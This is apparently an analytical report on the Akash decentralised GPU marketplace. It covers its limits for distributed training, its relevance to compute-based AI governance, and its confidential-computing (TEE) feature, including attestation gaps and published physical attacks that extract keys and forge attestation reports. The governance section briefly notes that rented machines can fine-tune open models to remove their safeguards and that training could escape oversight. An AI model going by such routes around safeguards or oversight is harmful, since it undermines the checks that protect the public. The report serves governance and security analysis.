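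For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of changes to the parameters takes up 140 GB. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second, the speed in Akash's sample provider listing, takes almost two minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers would take about 130 days. The links inside a modern GPU server can move the same amount in under a second. Adding distant GPUs speeds up the calculation but not the exchange, so most of them would spend their time waiting for data.

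Researchers are working on ways for machines to exchange less data during training. The programme for Osuri's ICML talk advertised "recent breakthroughs in distributed training algorithms". Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), described DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind method that divides a model into paths which communicate only occasionally. With paths of 150 million parameters, DiPaCo matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 45% less training time. Kembery considered such research still theoretical in July 2024, though that assessment may be out of date two years later. Better algorithms would also help the owners of large clusters, and they would not give Akash more GPUs.

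Many useful jobs avoid the problem because they fit on one machine. Inference with small and medium-sized models usually fits, and so does fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Tenants can also run many separate experiments at once without connecting them. Akash's size matters much less for this kind of work, as long as the right machine is free.

### What it means for AI governance

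Governments that want to oversee powerful AI have often focused on computing power because large clusters are expensive and hard to hide. Kembery worried that decentralised networks could weaken this approach, because someone might train or adapt a dangerous model on them unnoticed, and doubted that Akash would check its customers' identities as traditional clouds might. Still, Kembery judged the networks "very small", comparing 85 A100s on Akash with perhaps 5,400 at a mid-tier AI company.

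That comparison somewhat understated Akash's size, because it counted only one model of GPU. The first subsidy programme alone contracted 136 H100s. But the later figures support Kembery's conclusion. In early 2026 Akash had about as many GPUs as that programme had contracted two years earlier, while CoreWeave was adding hundreds of megawatts in a quarter.

Akash would be a poor choice for training a frontier model in secret because it has too little computing power. Kembery cites a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. By a rough calculation, even if all 334 GPUs were H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and slow connections did not reduce their output, they would need about 24 years to reach that threshold.

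Kembery's concern about smaller models is harder to dismiss. A single machine with eight H100s, which Akash can supply today, is enough to fine-tune many open models, including to remove their safeguards. The amount of computing needed for a given ability is also falling. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months. If that rate had continued from July 2024 to December 2026, a given ability would now need about one-eleventh as much computing. This makes Akash more relevant to the misuse of small models, though many other clouds offer the same machines, and a person with enough money can buy one.

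## Can a provider read or alter a customer's workload?

On an ordinary lease, a provider can read or alter a customer's workload. The customer's container runs under the provider's operating system, which "has full access to container memory", according to Akash Network's documentation. If a clinic rented a GPU to summarise patients' notes, the provider could copy the notes, the summaries and the model's weights (its learned parameters) from memory while the container kept running, and the clinic would probably never find out.

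The usual kinds of encryption don't prevent this. The clinic can encrypt the notes in transit and on the machine's disk, but an ordinary model can't work on encrypted text. The container has to decrypt the notes and hold them in memory as plain text, as Kerner (2026) explained in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. The decryption keys are in the same memory.

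A provider can also change the work, for example by swapping the model for a smaller, cheaper one or editing an answer before sending it back. The tenant can catch some of this by sending the same request to two providers and comparing the results, though a model may answer slightly differently on different hardware. Using a second provider also exposes the data to another stranger. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes this as a general trade-off in which extra operators make results easier to check but secrets harder to keep. Following Akash's advice to use several providers for better uptime therefore reduces privacy.

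### What Akash told customers with sensitive data

Javed's 2025 review recommended AkashML for medical, financial and legal data. By July 2026 Akash was describing the same market differently, with Osuri writing in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that the workloads with the most to gain from decentralised computing had been "completely blocked from adopting it". Osuri considered the earlier reliance on reputation and audits acceptable for a game server but not for medical records.

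These statements are hard to reconcile. Akash could reply that AkashML used only providers it trusted, though Javed did not argue this. Even then, a hospital would have been replacing one large company with AkashML and a provider whose name it might not know. Anil Murty, a member of Akash's staff, had anticipated the problem in Akash Network's *Confidential Computing*, a draft from May 2025. He warned that having tens or hundreds of independent owners was likely to become a challenge for growth, and named healthcare as a use that needed stronger protection.

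### What the July 2026 launch added

Akash's remedy is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

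A tenant asks for a TEE by adding one line to the configuration file, either `tee: cpu` or `tee: cpu-gpu`. Akash's software makes this a condition of the order, so only providers that advertise the feature can bid. Once there is a lease, the provider's software starts the container inside a Kata micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, so the provider's operating system can read only encrypted data. Akash puts the slowdown at about 1-5%.

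With `cpu-gpu`, an Nvidia GPU also runs in confidential mode. According to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, the feature's specification, this mode encrypts everything sent between the processor and the GPU and turns off performance counters that could leak information. It leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted, on the grounds that memory inside the chip's package is physically secure. A tenant who rents a GPU but writes only `cpu` gets none of this protection for the GPU.

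The container must come from a public registry, so a company that wants to keep its model's weights secret can't put them inside it. One of Akash's sample files nevertheless names its container "my-private-model". The company has to send the weights after the container starts, and preferably after checking the machine.

Encrypted memory also doesn't protect data on its way in. Osuri's demonstration sent a question to a small Llama model over unencrypted HTTP, so the provider could have read the question and the answer on its own network. The question, which continent the USA is in, wasn't sensitive, but a clinic that copied the example would expose its patients' notes while believing that the TEE hid them.

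### Why asking for a TEE doesn't prove there is one

The one-line request depends on the provider's honesty. The provider's software identifies machines with a TEE partly from labels that the provider attaches by hand, and a dishonest provider could mislabel an ordinary machine or run altered software. Akash Network concedes the general problem in a proposal for grading providers: "the provider controls the machine generating the report".

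Osuri's example included one safeguard, which was to accept bids only from providers whose advertised features a particular auditor had signed. This helps, but the tenant has to trust the auditor, and the version in Akash's documentation leaves the requirement out. Auditors also can't easily keep up with a growing network. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* describes manual checks as "proving challenging at scale".

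Remote attestation provides better evidence. The hardware signs a report identifying the environment and software that are running. The tenant sends a random 64-byte number, and the processor returns a report containing that number and a fingerprint of the software that started. The number shows that the report was produced for this request. The tenant checks the signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. A confidential GPU supplies a separate report, which the tenant checks against Nvidia's records.

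The tenant should also tie the report to the encrypted connection, because otherwise a provider could pass along a genuine report from another machine. Akash recommends this step but makes it optional. It is sensible to send anything secret only after all these checks.

The launch example performed no attestation. Osuri acknowledged this and said that regulated uses require it. Akash's documentation called the feature experimental, and Osuri warned that early users might receive no bids.

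Little seems to have changed since. Akash Network's current guide for providers, *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*, still describes the feature as experimental. Akash's command-line tool fetches a report and confirms that it is fresh, but the tenant must use other software to check the signature, certificates and fingerprint. The guide's test file uses an older request format that the final specification rejects. A bank with its own security engineers can work around these problems, but a small clinic probably can't.

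The shortage of bids may also last, because few GPUs qualify. Akash Network lists the H100, the H200 and several data-centre models from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation as eligible. The H100s and H200s in the current subsidy programme could qualify if the processors in their servers do too. The programme's A100s can't, and neither can the gaming cards that Homenode brings in from people's homes.

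### The cost on Hopper GPUs

On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, confidential mode limits transfers between processor and GPU to about 4 GB a second. At that speed, the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model take about 35 seconds to load. This delay matters little for an inference service that runs one model for days, but it can noticeably slow a service that keeps switching between models.

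Fitting the 140 GB of weights in GPU memory is a bigger problem. An H100 has only 80 GB, and an H200 has 141 GB, which leaves almost no memory for running the model. In practice the model needs at least two GPUs, and Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the fast links between them. If the weights are compressed to 35 GB, they fit on one H100 and load in about nine seconds, though the model may lose some quality.

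Tenants may also need to rent more ordinary memory, because the container's files must fit in the protected virtual machine's memory, where a compressed 10 GB container can expand to 20-30 GB.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them. They can also encrypt the connection to the processor in hardware, which removes the 4 GB limit. Osuri mentioned both improvements but not that, under the specification, the faster connection also needs a newer processor with Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO. This technology is new even to the largest clouds. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* announced what the company called an industry-first demonstration of the underlying standard with its Azure Boost system. Akash had already dropped its plan to contract 32 Blackwell B200s, so Hopper's limits will probably apply to much of its confidential computing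 for some time.

### Does it stop somebody with physical access?

Osuri wrote that memory encryption makes data inaccessible even to "anyone with physical access to the infrastructure". As a general claim, this is wrong. Encryption protects against some physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere, but researchers had shown nine months before the launch that it does not stop all of them.

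Three attacks published in 2025 extracted secrets from TEEs by tampering with the server. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on an older generation of Intel server processors. The third, TEE.fail, worked on newer ones (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers recovered cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

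Some of those keys sign attestation reports, so anyone who has one can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged Intel report that passed verification at the highest trust level. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also be used against Nvidia's GPU protection. A tenant could therefore do every check in the previous section correctly and still send data to a machine whose owner can read it.

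The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that Intel's protection does not cover such physical attacks. It listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, which include every Intel generation that Akash supports. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a robust fix needs hardware changes and isn't realistic in 2026.

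Osuri also wrote that tenants now need to trust only that the silicon works as its manufacturer specified. But Intel and AMD specifically exclude this kind of tampering, so a chip can work as specified and still not give the protection that Osuri promised.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that extracts a root secret, without physical access, from AMD's Milan processors, the oldest AMD generation that Akash accepts. Tenants can't use the `tee` line to avoid Milan, because it lets the provider choose the processor.

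At the average price in November 2026, $1,000 is about 15 days' rent for one H100, and the necessary skill is probably a greater obstacle than the money. Most tenants are unlikely targets, because few providers would go to this trouble to read a hobbyist's chatbot. A valuable model or trading strategy is more tempting, and Osuri named both as uses for the new feature.

### Why the operator's identity matters

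On Akash, an attacker may own the server, keep it in a private building and have months to work on it. An outsider who wants to tamper with a server at Google has to get past armed guards and biometric locks. An employee would risk discovery by colleagues, and Google itself would risk a business worth far more than one customer's data.

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting anyone join as a trusted node. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every TEE network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted its operators or started to. This counts against Akash, whose marketplace is open to anyone with a machine.

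One group of remedies tries to show where a machine is or who controls it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combined the processor's report with a second one from a security chip that the data centre's owner has certified. If the two match, the customer knows the workload is running inside that owner's facility. They built a version on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements the method needs. The method also assumes that the data centre's owner is honest, so it can't help when the owner is the suspect.

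Intel has proposed letting operators sign a statement that they control a particular processor. The Ritual engineer considered this the most important near-term development, but the tools had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. The value of a signature also depends on the signer's reputation. A separate registry, also called Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm who holds each processor, which is slow on a large network.

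Akash's grading proposal would sort providers into five levels. The middle level checks a provider's rough location from its internet address and network delays, which may reveal the region but not who can open the server. The highest level requires a registered business and an independent inspection of the building, including its physical security. This would be a real improvement for sensitive work, but an auditor can mark a provider at any level as offering confidential computing, so a careful tenant would have to ask for both that mark and a high level. The proposed deposits are meant to punish providers who misstate their hardware, and the proposal lists no penalties for spying on tenants. The code was still in pre-release in June 2026, as Akash Network's *akash-network/node v3.0.0-a0* (2026) shows.

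### Manifold Labs' stricter design

Manifold Labs, which runs a competing network called Targon, requires attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of Manifold Labs and Intel, describes the process. Each provider downloads a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. A key service releases the disk's key only after Intel has verified the processor's report and the software matches the expected fingerprint. The virtual machine must pass another check about every 72 minutes, and Targon stops sending work to any machine that fails.

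This fixes the main weakness in Akash's launch example, where the workload starts whether or not anyone checks the TEE. The design also ties each virtual machine to one internet address, so a provider can't easily copy it to another machine. But a provider whose address changes loses the virtual machine for good.

The paper is less convincing on physical attacks. Patidar and colleagues assume that a hostile provider has full physical control of the server, but that nobody can forge an attestation signature. The TEE.fail attack had disproved the second assumption nine months earlier. Customers also can't yet verify a machine themselves, so they have to trust Manifold Labs' checks. The paper leaves customer verification to future work.

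### What a hyperscaler's customer has to trust

In Akash's defense, much of this criticism also applies to the large clouds. Most of their customers don't ask for confidential computing and trust the company instead, as Murty pointed out in the 2025 draft, so Amazon, Microsoft or Google could technically read their data, just as an Akash provider could.

| Arrangement | Whom or what the customer must trust |
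|---|---|
| Ordinary Akash lease | The provider, for everything |
| Akash TEE without attestation | The provider's or an auditor's word that the TEE exists |
| Akash TEE with attestation | The chip makers, and the provider not to tamper with the machine |
| Ordinary hyperscaler machine | The hyperscaler, for everything |
| Hyperscaler's confidential machine | Usually the chip makers, plus the hyperscaler's buildings, staff and low-level software |

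A hyperscaler's customer at least knows which company to hold responsible. The technical guarantees are weaker than the marketing suggests, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that customers of all three large clouds still have to trust the operator. Amazon's Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, though Amazon signs a statement about what is running. Microsoft also signs evidence that a machine belongs to its cloud, but customers can't confirm that it runs the code it publishes. Google's standard confidential machines had no signature showing they were in a Google building.

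Google is ahead of Akash in making the checks usable. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space service could have Intel verify the environment before it receives any keys. Google also released free software that keeps prompts encrypted from the user's device until they are inside the TEE. Osuri's demonstration had neither protection.

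Some customers worry more about governments than about curious operators. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Demanding records is very different from ordering a provider to break into a TEE, but a company with this concern might still prefer a provider outside the United States. It would first need to know where the provider's machine is, which a standard attestation report doesn't include.
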